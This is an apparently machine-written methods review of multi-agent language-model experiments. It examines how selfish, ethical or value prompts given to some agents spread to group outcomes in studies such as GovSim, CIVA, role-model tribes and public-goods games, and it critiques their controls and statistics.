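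Suppose a model rates a harmful act 3.0 when alone, 3.6 after a discussion among copies with no objective, and 4.0 after a discussion in which one copy is told to be utilitarian. The objective's effect is 0.4, the difference between the ratings after the two discussions. Comparing the last rating with the lone model's would give 1.0, which includes the 0.6 increase from discussion without an objective. Comparing the group's ratings before and after the discussion with the utilitarian copy would also mix the effect of discussion with that of the objective.

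The group prompts also asked the copies to work towards a shared judgement and to reconsider their positions if warranted. Some of the shift may come from those requests rather than from what the copies said to each other. Either way, the no-objective arm needs the same number of agents, rounds of discussion and instructions about reaching agreement. It also needs to use the same model, because Keshmirian and colleagues found that the reasons for the shift varied between models. Some models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, and others became less sensitive to moral norms.

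### Objectives and instructions

A prompt that says "always share" will probably make the focal agent share, but that shows only that the model follows instructions. It doesn't test the effect of an ethical objective, because the experimenter has already worked out which move the objective requires. An agent given only the objective would have to work that out itself.

Changing the payoffs shows the difference, as in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the four agents play a single round, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 0.8, 2 or 6 before dividing it among them. An agent then gets back 0.2, 0.5 or 1.5 units for each unit it contributes. An agent that does exactly what its prompt implies will contribute the following amounts.

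| Prompt | Pot × 0.8 | Pot × 2 | Pot × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always contribute everything" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise the total payoff | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only the 0.8 multiplier distinguishes the obedient agent from the utilitarian one, because every contribution then shrinks the group's total and a utilitarian agent would give nothing. An agent that still gives everything may be following a command, or the word "utilitarian" may have made it more generous in general. In both cases the experimenter has changed the agent's behaviour without giving it the intended objective.

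Real prompts often fall between stating an ethical objective and directly instructing the agent which move to make. For example, "Be fair and cooperative" is worded as a value, but it also names a move in a game where the two moves are called "cooperate" and "defect". An arm with a direct instruction is still worth running if the researcher labels it correctly. It shows what happens to the group when the focal agent is certain to contribute. This gives a rough estimate of how much an objective could achieve through that agent's contributions.

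### A selfish newcomer

The best-known experiment of this kind gave the unusual agent a selfish objective. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource. In one setting, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, when the fishery collapses. Two other settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

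The researchers tested whether cooperation would survive a disruption by letting four agents run the resource for three months and then adding a fifth that knew nothing of what had happened. Its prompt described a newcomer who wants to make money, doesn't care whether any fish remain and is willing to break the rules. All the agents ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Over five runs in each setting, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. The equality of the agents' gains fell from 94 to 72, on a scale where 100 means perfect equality.

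The newcomer runs differ from the standard ones in more than the selfish objective. The standard runs had five agents from the start, so nobody arrived late or without knowing the group's history. In the newcomer runs, each resident's prompt also included a sentence that the standard prompts lacked, "You care about your village and its people." That sentence may have made the residents more cooperative, in which case the comparison understates the harm from the newcomer's objective. It may also have made them easier to exploit.

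Arriving late lowers the equality score even if nobody behaves selfishly. If every agent took 10 tons in each month it was present, the residents would finish with 120 tons each and the newcomer with 90. If the score covers all 12 months, it would be about 96 instead of 100. The experiment lacks an arm in which a newcomer with no objective added to its prompt joins the same caring residents in the fourth month. Another arm could tell the newcomer to want the whole village to prosper, which would make the experiment a test of an ethical objective.

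Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15 with the newcomer. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.46, so a gap at least this large would be common even if the newcomer made no difference. All five lake runs lasted the year both with and without the newcomer. The drop came from the pasture and the river, where 3 of the 10 standard runs survived and none of the newcomer runs did.

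The figures for gain are even less reliable. Piatti and colleagues report a fall from 66.0 to 34.8 units per agent, but the detailed results raise two problems. In the pasture, every newcomer run collapsed, with an average gain of 11.5 units. But a pasture that starts at 100 units and ends below 5 must have yielded at least 95, or an average of 19 for each of five agents, so the newcomer runs probably count gain differently. For the lake, the detailed results compare the newcomer runs with a baseline of 108.8, which is GPT-4 Turbo's figure. GPT-4o's baseline was 71.4 and the newcomer runs averaged 81.0, so if those runs used GPT-4o, gain in the lake rose.

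In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the residents changed the newcomer's behaviour. The newcomer took a large amount in its first month, the residents discussed this with it, and it then took less. An average over the whole run would combine the effect of the selfish objective with the residents' success in restraining the newcomer. The first catch is a better measure of the objective's effect on the newcomer, because the residents haven't yet had a chance to react. Later catches show how long that effect lasts when the newcomer interacts with the residents.

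GovSim's standard runs also gave the agents an objective. Every agent's rules include the sentence "Each fisherman's goal is to optimize his income in the long run." The newcomer's text therefore changed the goal from long-term to short-term self-interest. If a researcher added a utilitarian text to the same rules, the agent's prompt would contain two conflicting goals, and a weak effect might only mean that the agent followed the original one. Rules for a no-objective arm should describe the payoffs without giving the players a goal.

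### Keeping the partner the same

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used a cleaner design to study personality. One agent's prompt described a high or low level of a single "Big Five" personality trait, a standard set in psychology. Its partner, the "Generic Agent", never had a personality prompt.

In one task the focal agent was a buyer who demanded a full refund, and the partner was a seller who wanted the buyer to remove a bad review. Buyers with a highly agreeable personality gave up more than 40 percent of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers' concessions stayed below 10 percent for most of the conversation. In another task the two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a burning museum, starting from opposite rankings. They reached agreement in 90 percent of conversations when the focal agent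 was agreeable and 70 percent when it was disagreeable.

Because the seller's prompt never changed, a different seller personality can't explain these gaps. The seller's reactions could, since it was free to respond differently to a warm buyer and a hostile one. The refund that the buyer gives up reflects the buyer's own conduct, though the seller's replies may have influenced it. Agreement depends on both agents, so it is closer to a group effect. Measuring the spillover effect would also require the seller's concessions.

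The experiment compares high and low levels of each trait but has no focal agent without a trait prompt, so it can't show whether the agreeable text made the agent more generous than usual or the disagreeable text made it less generous. The agreement rates are all multiples of 10 percent, which would fit ten conversations per condition. If there were ten, the gap between 90 and 70 percent would be two conversations. The adjectives for high agreeableness include "cooperative", so some of the difference in concessions may come from an instruction to concede.

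The same text could have different effects in different games. Highly neurotic agents reached agreement about the artworks in 90 percent of conversations, compared with 30 percent for calm agents, but in the refund dispute the rates were 0 and 10 percent respectively. An experimenter who tested only one game could easily overgeneralize about what an objective does.

A partner without a personality prompt isn't neutral, because it has the model's default character, which may be highly cooperative. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their generic agent may have influenced the conversations. Repeating the experiment with a few different partners, each kept constant across arms, would show whether the focal agent's objective has the same effect on a tough negotiator as on an easy one.

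### Two agents in a group of ten

When a single focal agent might go unnoticed in a large group, experimenters can use a small minority instead. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports such an experiment within a larger study of "alignment backfire", in which text meant to make agents safer makes the group behave worse. Ten agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, a fixed script introduced sexual pressure, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. Each agent wrote one message per turn.

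The experiment used an ethical text and a shorter corrective text. The ethical text, about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, told agents to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. The corrective text told agents who were protecting others to "address specific individuals by name rather than speaking about the group as a whole". Fukui took this idea from group therapy for offenders, where talk about what "everyone" should do can help people avoid confronting what one person did.

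The outcome was a "collective pathology index", calculated from keywords and punctuation in the messages:

index = *z*(private monologue) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective language).

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average, and a higher index is worse. Private monologue is text in brackets or between asterisks, and Fukui treats it as a sign of withdrawal from the group.

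The Japanese-language part of the experiment had 15 runs in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Text for two agents | Text for the other eight | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | None | None | −0.674 |
| Two ethical agents | Ethical | None | +0.219 |
| Two corrected agents | Ethical and corrective | Ethical | +0.455 |

The groups in which two agents had the corrective instruction scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than the groups with no instruction (Hedges' *g*, 95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 1.65). A permutation test, which shuffles the condition labels many times to see how often chance produces so large a gap, gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fukui concludes that two such agents were enough to raise the group's pathology above the level with no instruction.

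The design doesn't support that conclusion, because all ten prompts differ between the two conditions. The eight partners went from no text to the ethical text, which may account for part or all of the gap. Comparing the corrected groups with the groups that had two ethical agents doesn't isolate the effect of the corrective text either, since the partners' prompts differ there too. The second gap was also small, at 0.15 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.91. The right comparison is with groups of ten agents that all have the ethical text and no correction. Fukui ran such groups in an earlier phase, but index scores can't be compared across phases because each score is relative to the other runs in its phase.

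This also explains why the corrected groups in the English-language runs had an average index of exactly zero, which Fukui reads as a sign that the corrective text did neither harm nor good. The three Japanese averages in the table add up to zero, as they should if the scores are relative to the average of those 45 runs. English had only one condition in this phase, so its average had to be zero whatever the agents did.

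In the corrected groups, the two corrected agents had an average index of +1.735, and their eight partners averaged +0.135. Fukui takes this to mean that the agents meant to repair the group became its main source of harm. The corrected pair did score far higher per agent, although that difference also had a p-value of 0.054. But there were four times as many partners, and measured from the no-instruction average of −0.674, they account for about 57 percent of the group's rise and the corrected pair for 43 percent. No part of the partners' rise is a demonstrated spillover effect, because their own prompts had changed.

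A direct test found no evidence of spillover. If the corrected agents had set an example, their groups should have referred to individuals more often. But their ratio of group words to individual references was 113 to 1, almost the same as the 114 to 1 in the groups with two ethical agents.

Even with the right comparison, the experiment would provide little evidence about objectives, because the corrective text prescribes a way of speaking, not a goal. Fukui's groups with two ethical agents are more relevant, because the other eight agents had no added text, like those in the no-instruction groups. An earlier study in the same paper also included both conditions, with 15 runs of each in two languages. In English, two ethical agents lowered the index from 1.27 to 0.32. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, that difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, with a p-value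 of about 0.02 in an ordinary t-test. In Japanese, the index rose slightly, from −0.52 to −0.34, much less than the rise from −0.67 to 0.22 in the later experiment.

The English result is the best evidence in the paper that a minority's ethical text changed a group's outcome, but it comes from an exploratory study with many possible comparisons. The study also had no arm with neutral text, so any 200-token text might have had some effect. The two agents given the ethical text were asked to use protective language, which the index counts, so they could lower the group's score without changing anyone else's behaviour. Scoring only their eight partners, and comparing them with agents in the same positions in the no-instruction groups, would show whether the pair influenced them.

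## Changing the share of agents that hold a value

Fukui gave the ethical text to two of ten agents. Repeating the experiment with four, six and eight would show how the group's outcome changes as more agents receive the text. This is a prevalence design, where prevalence is the share of agents to which the experimenter gives a particular value. It can answer questions that an experiment with one focal agent can't, such as how many cooperative agents a group needs to avoid collapse.

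### Reading a prevalence curve

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set the exact proportion of agents with each attitude. They ask a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) to write a strategy for a repeated game with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and then to turn the strategy into code. Running the code needs no further calls to the model, so the researchers can test many mixes of the two attitudes in groups of 4 to 256 agents, with 200 random draws of strategies for each mix. They also word each attitude in four ways, so that results don't depend on a single wording.

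Two of their games show that a curve's shape can come from the rules as well as from the agents. The first is a version of the contribution game in which each player has 1 unit and gives all or nothing. With *n* players and *c* cooperators, the group earns *n* + *c* units per round. If each agent's moves depended only on its own strategy, the average total would rise in a straight line as Collective agents replaced Selfish ones. A bend would be evidence that agents react to one another.

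In the second game, every player receives 2 units if at least half the group cooperates, and each defector keeps 1 unit whether or not that happens. A group of 16 with 7 cooperators earns 9 units, while a group with 8 earns 40. One extra cooperator therefore more than quadruples the total, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. This makes a sudden jump in a prevalence curve weak evidence that a value has spread from agent to agent. Running the same mixes with scripted agents, which don't respond to what others do, would show how much of the jump comes from the game's payoff rules alone.

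### A community that has to feed itself

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, apply a prevalence design to ten values in a simulated town called CIVA. In the main experiment, 25 GPT-4o agents start with 7 to 9 units of resources each, and a resident that can't pay a daily living cost of about 1 unit dies. Residents earn resources at three factories, which can produce 25 units a day in total. A factory with *n* workers produces

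capacity × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))),

and the workers share the output equally. Residents can also send messages, make gifts, pay to raise a new resident, attack each other, or propose that one factory absorb another.

The production formula makes it very hard for the town to survive. If the 25 residents spread themselves evenly across the factories, they produce about 17 units a day but need about 25. If they merge all the factories into one, they produce almost exactly 25. The town's survival therefore depends partly on whether its residents are willing to merge factories.

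An attack on a resident with equal resources has a 50 percent chance of success, and the chance rises with the attacker's advantage. A successful attack removes the victim from the town and gives the victim's resources to the attacker, while a failed one carries no direct penalty. An agent that doesn't care about others therefore has little reason not to attack, apart from fear of retaliation.

The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which identifies ten that people recognise across cultures. They include benevolence (care for the people one is close to), power (control over people and resources), tradition (respect for inherited customs) and security. For each value, the researchers had GPT-4o write one prompt that emphasises it and one that removes it. They first gave every resident the same prompt, ran each condition three times, and compared the results with runs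 that had no value prompt.

Their main outcome is the normalised area under the population curve:

nAUP = (1/*T*) × Σ *N*ₜ/*N*₀,

where *N*₀ is the starting population, *N*ₜ is the population on day *t*, and *T* is the number of days. A town that stays at its starting size scores 1, and one that grows scores more. The measure doesn't distinguish a slow loss from a late disaster. Over 50 days, a town of 25 that drops to 20 at once and stays there scores 0.8, and so does a town that keeps all 25 residents for 40 days and then dies out.

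When every resident had the same prompt, removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation (excitement and novelty) kept the population low. Removing tradition produced an early boom, while conformity made almost no difference. These are group effects of giving everyone a value. They can't include a spillover effect, because at 100 percent prevalence there are no partners with an unchanged prompt.

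### The reported tipping points

Zhang and colleagues then set the prevalence of benevolence, tradition and power to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, again with three runs per condition. They report that nAUP changes abruptly at about 25 percent prevalence when the prompt removes benevolence, and at about 75 percent when it emphasises power.

These runs began with 15 residents, not 25. If the factories' capacity stayed the same, 15 residents in a single merged factory would produce about 23 units a day and need only 15, so the town would have room to grow that the larger one lacked. Zhang and colleagues define prevalence as the probability that an agent receives the value. If the program draws independently for each resident, the share who receive it varies more between runs in a smaller town. A 25 percent condition would give the value to 3.75 residents on average, with a standard deviation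 of about 1.7. In roughly one run in seven, six or more residents would have it, or at least 40 percent of the town. About one time in ten, a run from the 50 percent condition would have no more residents with the value than a run from the 25 percent condition.

The runs at 25 percent, the lowest share above zero, provide very little evidence about what a single agent can do, because only about 8 percent of them would have one or no residents who hold the value.

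The five levels are also widely spaced, so a sharp change "around 25 percent" could lie anywhere between 0 and 50. The paper's descriptions of where the changes occur differ too. Its appendix places the abrupt change for benevolence and tradition near 50 percent. For emphasised power, it reports that nAUP is already close to zero at about 50 percent, which leaves little room for a further fall at 75.

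With three runs per level, chance can easily make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a town that survives scores 1.2 and one that collapses scores 0.3. The average of three runs can then only be about 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, so it would move in steps even if the risk of collapse rose smoothly with prevalence. Emphasising benevolence for all residents reportedly gave nearly twice the nAUP of emphasising it for 75 percent. This jump looks particularly doubtful because GPT-4o already scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence on a questionnaire with no value prompt.

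The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for a threshold. The population was smaller when more residents rejected benevolence and larger when more rejected tradition, in line with the runs where everyone had the same prompt. Locating a threshold would require exact numbers of agents, more closely spaced levels around the suspected point, and the share of runs that collapse at each level.

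The reported totals also do not show any spillover onto residents without a value prompt. These residents are the majority at 25 percent prevalence, so the researchers could compare their attacks and gifts with those in the 0 percent condition.

### Distance to collapse

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents a town could lose and still recover. They gave half the residents a value prompt, started towns with between 3 and 33 residents, and estimated how the population tends to change from each size. In their model, the expected change is zero at two sizes. The larger size is stable, so a town that drifts away from it tends to return. The smaller size is unstable, and a town that falls below it tends to keep shrinking. The difference between the two is the number of residents a town at the stable size can lose before it is more likely to shrink further than recover.

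| Prompt given to half the residents | Gap between the two sizes, in residents |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Benevolence removed | 5.4 |
| Power removed | 11.2 |
| Tradition removed | 21.4 |

The result for benevolence is large and consistent with the population runs. The gain from removing tradition is only 2.4 residents, so that result needs more evidence.

The researchers look for that support in critical slowing down, the tendency of systems near a tipping point to recover slowly from disturbances. Slow recovery makes each day's deviation from the average closely resemble the previous day's. The correlation between successive deviations was 0.985 at baseline, 0.993 without benevolence, 0.989 without power and 0.958 without tradition. The order matches the table, but the figures come from the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmation. A steadily growing or shrinking population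 also produces a correlation close to 1, regardless of how stable the town later becomes, and many of these towns started far from their stable size.

### Removing a value adds another one

Emphasising power lowered the population, but removing power brought the town closer to collapse. The two prompts do not simply raise and lower one value, because the prompt that removes power also gives agents an egalitarian objective. It tells them that they "value equality, fairness, and mutual respect" and avoid hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues report that these residents enforced equality so strongly that they had little incentive to expand.

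The wording of the game may have contributed. When residents decide whether to pay for a merger, their instructions call it a "workplace conquest" and name an attacker and a defender. An agent that has just read that it rejects domination might refuse for that reason, even though mergers allow a large town to feed itself. Describing the same decision as "combining two factories" would test this explanation.

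Other removal prompts have the same problem. The one for benevolence gives the agent a selfish objective, to focus on its own advantage. The one for stimulation tells it to value security, another of the ten values under study. Comparing agents "with" and "without" a value therefore compares two objectives and doesn't isolate the effect of one.

The researchers say they excluded role-play instructions so that only values would differ. But every resident's prompt puts the value text under the heading "ROLE" and tells the agent to "stay fully in character". That instruction is the same in all conditions, but agents have much more to act out when the value text describes their character. Some of the measured effect may come from agents exaggerating the role they were given.

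### Labels from another model

To explain the population results, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to count seven kinds of behaviour in the logs, including cooperation, betrayal and deception. Betrayal was more frequent when more agents had power emphasised (a correlation of 0.87) and less frequent when more agents had it removed (−0.87). Sycophancy was more frequent when more agents had benevolence emphasised (0.79), as was cooperation when more had tradition emphasised (0.93).

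Emphasising power also went with more cooperation (0.67), which the researchers call counterintuitive. This may be because the labelling instructions list "proposing joint attacks" as an example of cooperation. In one published log, a resident who values power invites another to join "a guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacks the one it invited. The invitation could count as cooperation under those instructions. The researchers' "social capital" score, based on cooperation minus betrayal, has the same flaw.

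GPT-5 also read the agents' private thoughts, which tend to repeat the language of their prompts. One agent whose prompt praises power writes that it must act "to gain power and respect". GPT-5 may therefore label behaviour as power-seeking partly because of the prompt's vocabulary. The researchers checked 30 labelled three-day stretches by hand and found no errors, but the overall error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Counting the deaths, gifts and attacks in the simulation's records would avoid the problem.

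Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model may share biases with the agents. They also warn that prompting produces temporary tendencies and can't guarantee that one value changes without the others. Scarcity makes cooperation unusually important in their town, they add, and the thresholds for collapse depend on the model. They repeated the experiments with Mistral Medium 3, a 2025 model, and found similar patterns on a different scale. They also ran towns of 100 residents with benevolence emphasised or removed, three times each, and the populations again moved in opposite directions. These checks make the effect of benevolence more credible, but the larger towns didn't test for a tipping point because they compared only the two opposite prompts.

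### Followers that change their values

A prevalence level describes the mix of values at the start. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, show how far the mix can shift afterwards. They put seven GPT-4o followers in a simulated tribe for 30 days. Some have a selfish moral type. The others, whom the researchers group as prosocial, care about everyone, about those who return favours, or about their own family. Each day an agent plans, acts, reads a digest of what others did, rates the role model, and revises a set of numbers that represent its values. The outcome adds the agent's scores for alliances and sharing, then subtracts those for exploitation and robbery:

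score = (alliance + sharing) − (exploitation + robbery).

Each part runs from −1 to 1, so the total runs from −4 to 4.

The four versions of the game, which the researchers ran three times each, differ in who the followers can look up to.

- In the first, a consistently generous elder called Yuri is the only role model. The selfish followers' average score rose from −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five, almost level with the prosocial followers' 0.90.
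- In the second, Yuri turns selfish on day 15. Both groups' scores dropped at once. The prosocial followers then recovered, while the selfish ones mostly stayed below zero.
- In the third, Yuri competes with a warlord who wants to dominate the tribe. Both groups ended up less prosocial than with Yuri alone.
- In the fourth, there is no established role model, but a prophecy tells the tribe that one ordinary follower will lead it to prosperity. In one case, that follower's average rating rose from about 7 out of 10 to more than 9.5, and a selfish agent's value score climbed from −0.6 to 3.2.

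The researchers then changed the first game in three ways to find out why followers imitate Yuri. They made his generous acts fail, told followers that his success was beyond their reach, or removed the daily reflection on the role model.

| Version of the first game | Selfish followers, days 1–5 | Selfish followers, days 26–30 | Prosocial followers, days 1–5 | Prosocial followers, days 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
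| Original | −0.16 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Yuri's acts fail | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.62 | 0.73 |
| Success out of reach | −0.71 | −0.21 | −0.59 | 0.63 |
| No reflection | −0.61 | −0.06 | −0.62 | 0.68 |

Selfish followers barely changed when generosity brought no benefit. Liao and colleagues describe the overall process as identity-driven conformity, but this result looks more like agents copying a strategy that works. The prosocial followers ended at 0.73 even with a failing role model, so they seem to have needed much less persuasion.

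The final scores are a safer guide than the changes over time, which are harder to compare because the altered versions already had much lower scores in the first five days. The settings for an ordinary follower imply a starting score of −0.7, which is close to the early scores in the altered versions but not in the original. Either the original followers changed very quickly, or they started from different values. Prosocial followers gained 0.64 with a successful Yuri and 1.35 with a failing one, so the changes alone would suggest that a failing Yuri inspired them more.

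Removing reflection also interferes with the measurement of agents' values, as well as with their learning, because reflection is the step in which agents revise their value scores. Liao and colleagues' March 2026 preprint swaps the first two rows in its table of results for the three variants. In the version published at the ACL conference in July, the table matches the text.

Yuri starts with 396 health points and his followers start with 24, so they may be imitating him because he is rich rather than because he is generous. A test with an equally rich but selfish elder, and no rival elder, would show whether followers copy any rich agent. Giving a generous elder only 24 health points would show whether generosity attracts followers without wealth.

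Selfish followers' scores stayed near or below zero in runs without a role model, which provides some support for the main claim. The rise with a role model also appeared with 12 and 17 followers, and when MiniMax-M2.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o, although selfish followers reached only 0.36 and 0.24 with those models, respectively.

The agents' behaviour changed less than their reported values did. Exploitation and robbery together fell by about 65 percent between the first days and the last. But selfish followers still hardly ever shared food and kept exploiting resources far more than prosocial followers did, even as the two groups' value scores became nearly identical.

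### When the mix doesn't last

If agents adopt the values of those around them, a group that starts with 25 percent benevolent members may soon have a much larger or smaller share. Deaths and births can have the same effect. In CIVA, residents reread their original value prompt every day, but those who reject benevolence may kill the others, and raising new residents changes the proportions again. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), whose simulation Liao and colleagues built on, compares how long agents of each moral type live. It also includes a condition that hides agents' types from one another, which would help separate responses to a known type from responses to conduct.

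Willis and colleagues study a third route, in which people replace their agents. They simulated 512 users who compare results with a random peer and sometimes copy that peer's choice of model and attitude. Users are more likely to copy a peer who earned more. In larger groups, the population settled into a mostly Selfish mix with low total payoffs. An experiment that held the mix constant would measure how well a mostly Collective group performs, but not whether the group would stay that way.

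Experimenters can record each day how many living agents have each assigned value and what those agents are doing. The main comparison should still be between the groups as the experimenter first composed them. Sorting agents by their final values would compare survivors and converts, and the treatment partly determines which agents survive or convert.

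## Separating the objective from the conduct others see

Partners don't normally see the focal agent's prompt or reward function, so an ethical objective can change their behaviour only through something they can observe, such as the focal agent's moves, its messages, or a visible label like "altruist". A spillover effect alone doesn't show which of these the partners responded to. If the moves alone produce the effect, a very short program that makes the same moves would influence a group as much as an agent with a utilitarian objective. If the label alone produces it, an agent could gain its partners' cooperation without behaving any better.

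### Replacing the agent with a script

A scripted agent follows a fixed rule and has no stated objective. Tennant and colleagues used scripted agents as opponents to distinguish between their trained agents. Here, a scripted agent instead replaces the focal agent, and the researcher measures what its partners do.

If the partners respond to the script just as they did to a utilitarian agent, that agent's conduct is enough to explain their response. The objective may still have caused that conduct, since the agent might have given nothing without it. The result only makes it unlikely that the objective also influenced the partners through a label or messages.

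A weaker response to the script is harder to interpret. The difference may come from the label, the messages or the script's rigidity. A utilitarian agent might give more after its partners do, which a script that always gives 10 units can't imitate. A closer copy would replay the moves of a real utilitarian agent from an earlier run, or follow a rule fitted to many such runs.

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put zero, one or two scripted "Anchoring Agents" into groups of ten. These anchors contributed everything they had in every round. The other agents in a group all ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each group played ten rounds of the contribution game with a pot that tripled, so each agent got back 0.3 units for every unit it gave. Some groups saw each agent's contribution after every round, while others saw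 only the average. The researchers told some groups that the game would end after ten rounds and told the rest that it would continue indefinitely. They ran each of the 36 combinations three times.

In groups without anchors, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One anchor raised this slope by 2.9 points, which kept contributions almost level, and two anchors raised it by 4.3 points, so contributions rose by about 1.2 points per round. Making individual contributions public raised the slope by 3.1 points, about as much as one anchor did. Hu and colleagues report no separate effect of knowing when the game would end.

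These figures come from a regression in which DeepSeek-V3 is the reference model, so they don't describe all three models equally well. Gemini's slope was 4.4 points higher than DeepSeek's, which implies that its contributions rose even without an anchor. GPT-4.1 started 12 points higher and declined faster.

The analysis leaves out the anchors' own contributions, so the change is a spillover effect on the other agents. The agents couldn't talk and saw only each other's contributions, so the anchors' contributions must have caused it. This shows that generous conduct is enough to influence these partners. The experiment can't show whether an altruistic objective would add anything, because it has no arm in which a language model with that objective takes the anchor's place.

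### Did the partners adopt the norm?

Hu and colleagues claim that the partners complied with the anchors' example without adopting a norm of cooperation. Part of their evidence comes from asking each agent, before it chose, what share it expected the others to contribute. They then split each contribution into three parts:

contribution = others' actual average + (expected average − actual average) + (contribution − expected average).

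The first bracket measures how far the agent misjudged the others, and the second measures how much more or less it gave than it expected them to give. Anchors lowered the first by 5.0 points and the second by 4.1. The researchers conclude that the agents became more pessimistic and also began to free-ride on the anchors.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. The two brackets add up to an agent's contribution minus the others' average. Without anchors, that difference averages zero across the group. With two anchors that give everything and eight ordinary agents that give an average share *c*, it averages

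*c* − (2 + 7*c*)/9 = −2(1 − *c*)/9,

which is negative whenever the ordinary agents give less than everything. If both reported figures refer to groups with two anchors, they add up to −9.1 points, which is the value for *c* = 59 percent. Agents in the groups without anchors started at about 55 percent. Agents that behaved exactly as before would therefore produce nearly the same total, so the figures don't show that anyone became less willing to cooperate.

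The words in the agents' written reasoning provide little evidence either way. With two anchors, words about risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, words about self-interest fell from 1.31 to 1.29, and words about cooperation stayed at 1.75.

The transfer test is more informative. After round 10, each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers" and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents from groups with anchors did not contribute significantly more than agents from groups without them. This is consistent with the claim that the anchors had no lasting influence, though the test could have missed a small one. An agent that had adopted a norm of matching what others give might also give little to strangers it knows nothing about.

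The one exception was GPT-4.1 agents that had seen public contributions and two anchors. They gave more in the new game, with an estimated interaction of 2.14 tokens out of 10. The statistical model had many possible interactions, so one with a p-value just below 0.05 could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues instead call it a lingering "strategic mask". But the new game had removed the anchors and the earlier audience, and continued cooperation there was supposed to show that agents had adopted the norm. No result could have counted against the claim if low contributions are treated as mere compliance and high ones as a mask.

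### How much partners respond to conduct

A scripted player can influence only partners that respond to its moves, and models differ greatly in how much they respond. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models against one opponent that always cooperates and one that always defects. Its simulation, MoralSim, uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player contribution game. Each game has a neutral version and three in which cooperating is the ethical choice, because it honours a contract, protects users' privacy or avoids environmental harm. The prompts include no explicit goal, the players can't talk to each other, and some runs add a risk of bankruptcy.

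The cooperation percentages below are averages of the published scores over the four versions, with and without the risk of bankruptcy. For the contribution game, the figure is the share of money contributed. The last column is the average difference between the two opponents, in percentage points.

| Model | Dilemma, cooperator | Dilemma, defector | Contribution game, cooperator | Contribution game, defector | Difference |
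|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 15 | 95 | 39 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 24 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 5 | 61 | 59 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 35 | 84 | 61 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 38 | 7 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 23 | 76 | 46 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 15 | 37 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 53 | 83 | 76 | 1 |

If GPT-4o-mini played the partners in an experiment on ethical objectives, the focal agent's moves would probably have little effect on them. A spillover effect near zero would then reflect the choice of partner and provide very little evidence about the objective. Running always-cooperate and always-defect scripts in the focal agent's place before the experiment shows whether the partners respond to conduct at all.

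Averages can also hide strong responses in particular situations. In the contribution game with a contract, DeepSeek-R1 always gave everything to the cooperator but only 8 to 10 percent to the defector. One full contribution in 12 rounds would be 8.3 percent, so it may have honoured the contract once and then stopped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma about privacy, GPT-4o cooperated more with the defector than with the cooperator (75 versus 40 percent without the risk of bankruptcy). This may be because, in its prompt, watchdogs expose the firms only if both violate privacy, so a firm with a cooperative rival can violate it without being caught. With five runs per condition, some of these averages are very uncertain.

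Generous conduct can even make partners less generous. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer models in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's remaining units. One language model played with five identical scripts, without knowing they were scripts. Its average total contribution depended on how much the scripts gave.

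| Model | Scripts always give 0 | Scripts always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

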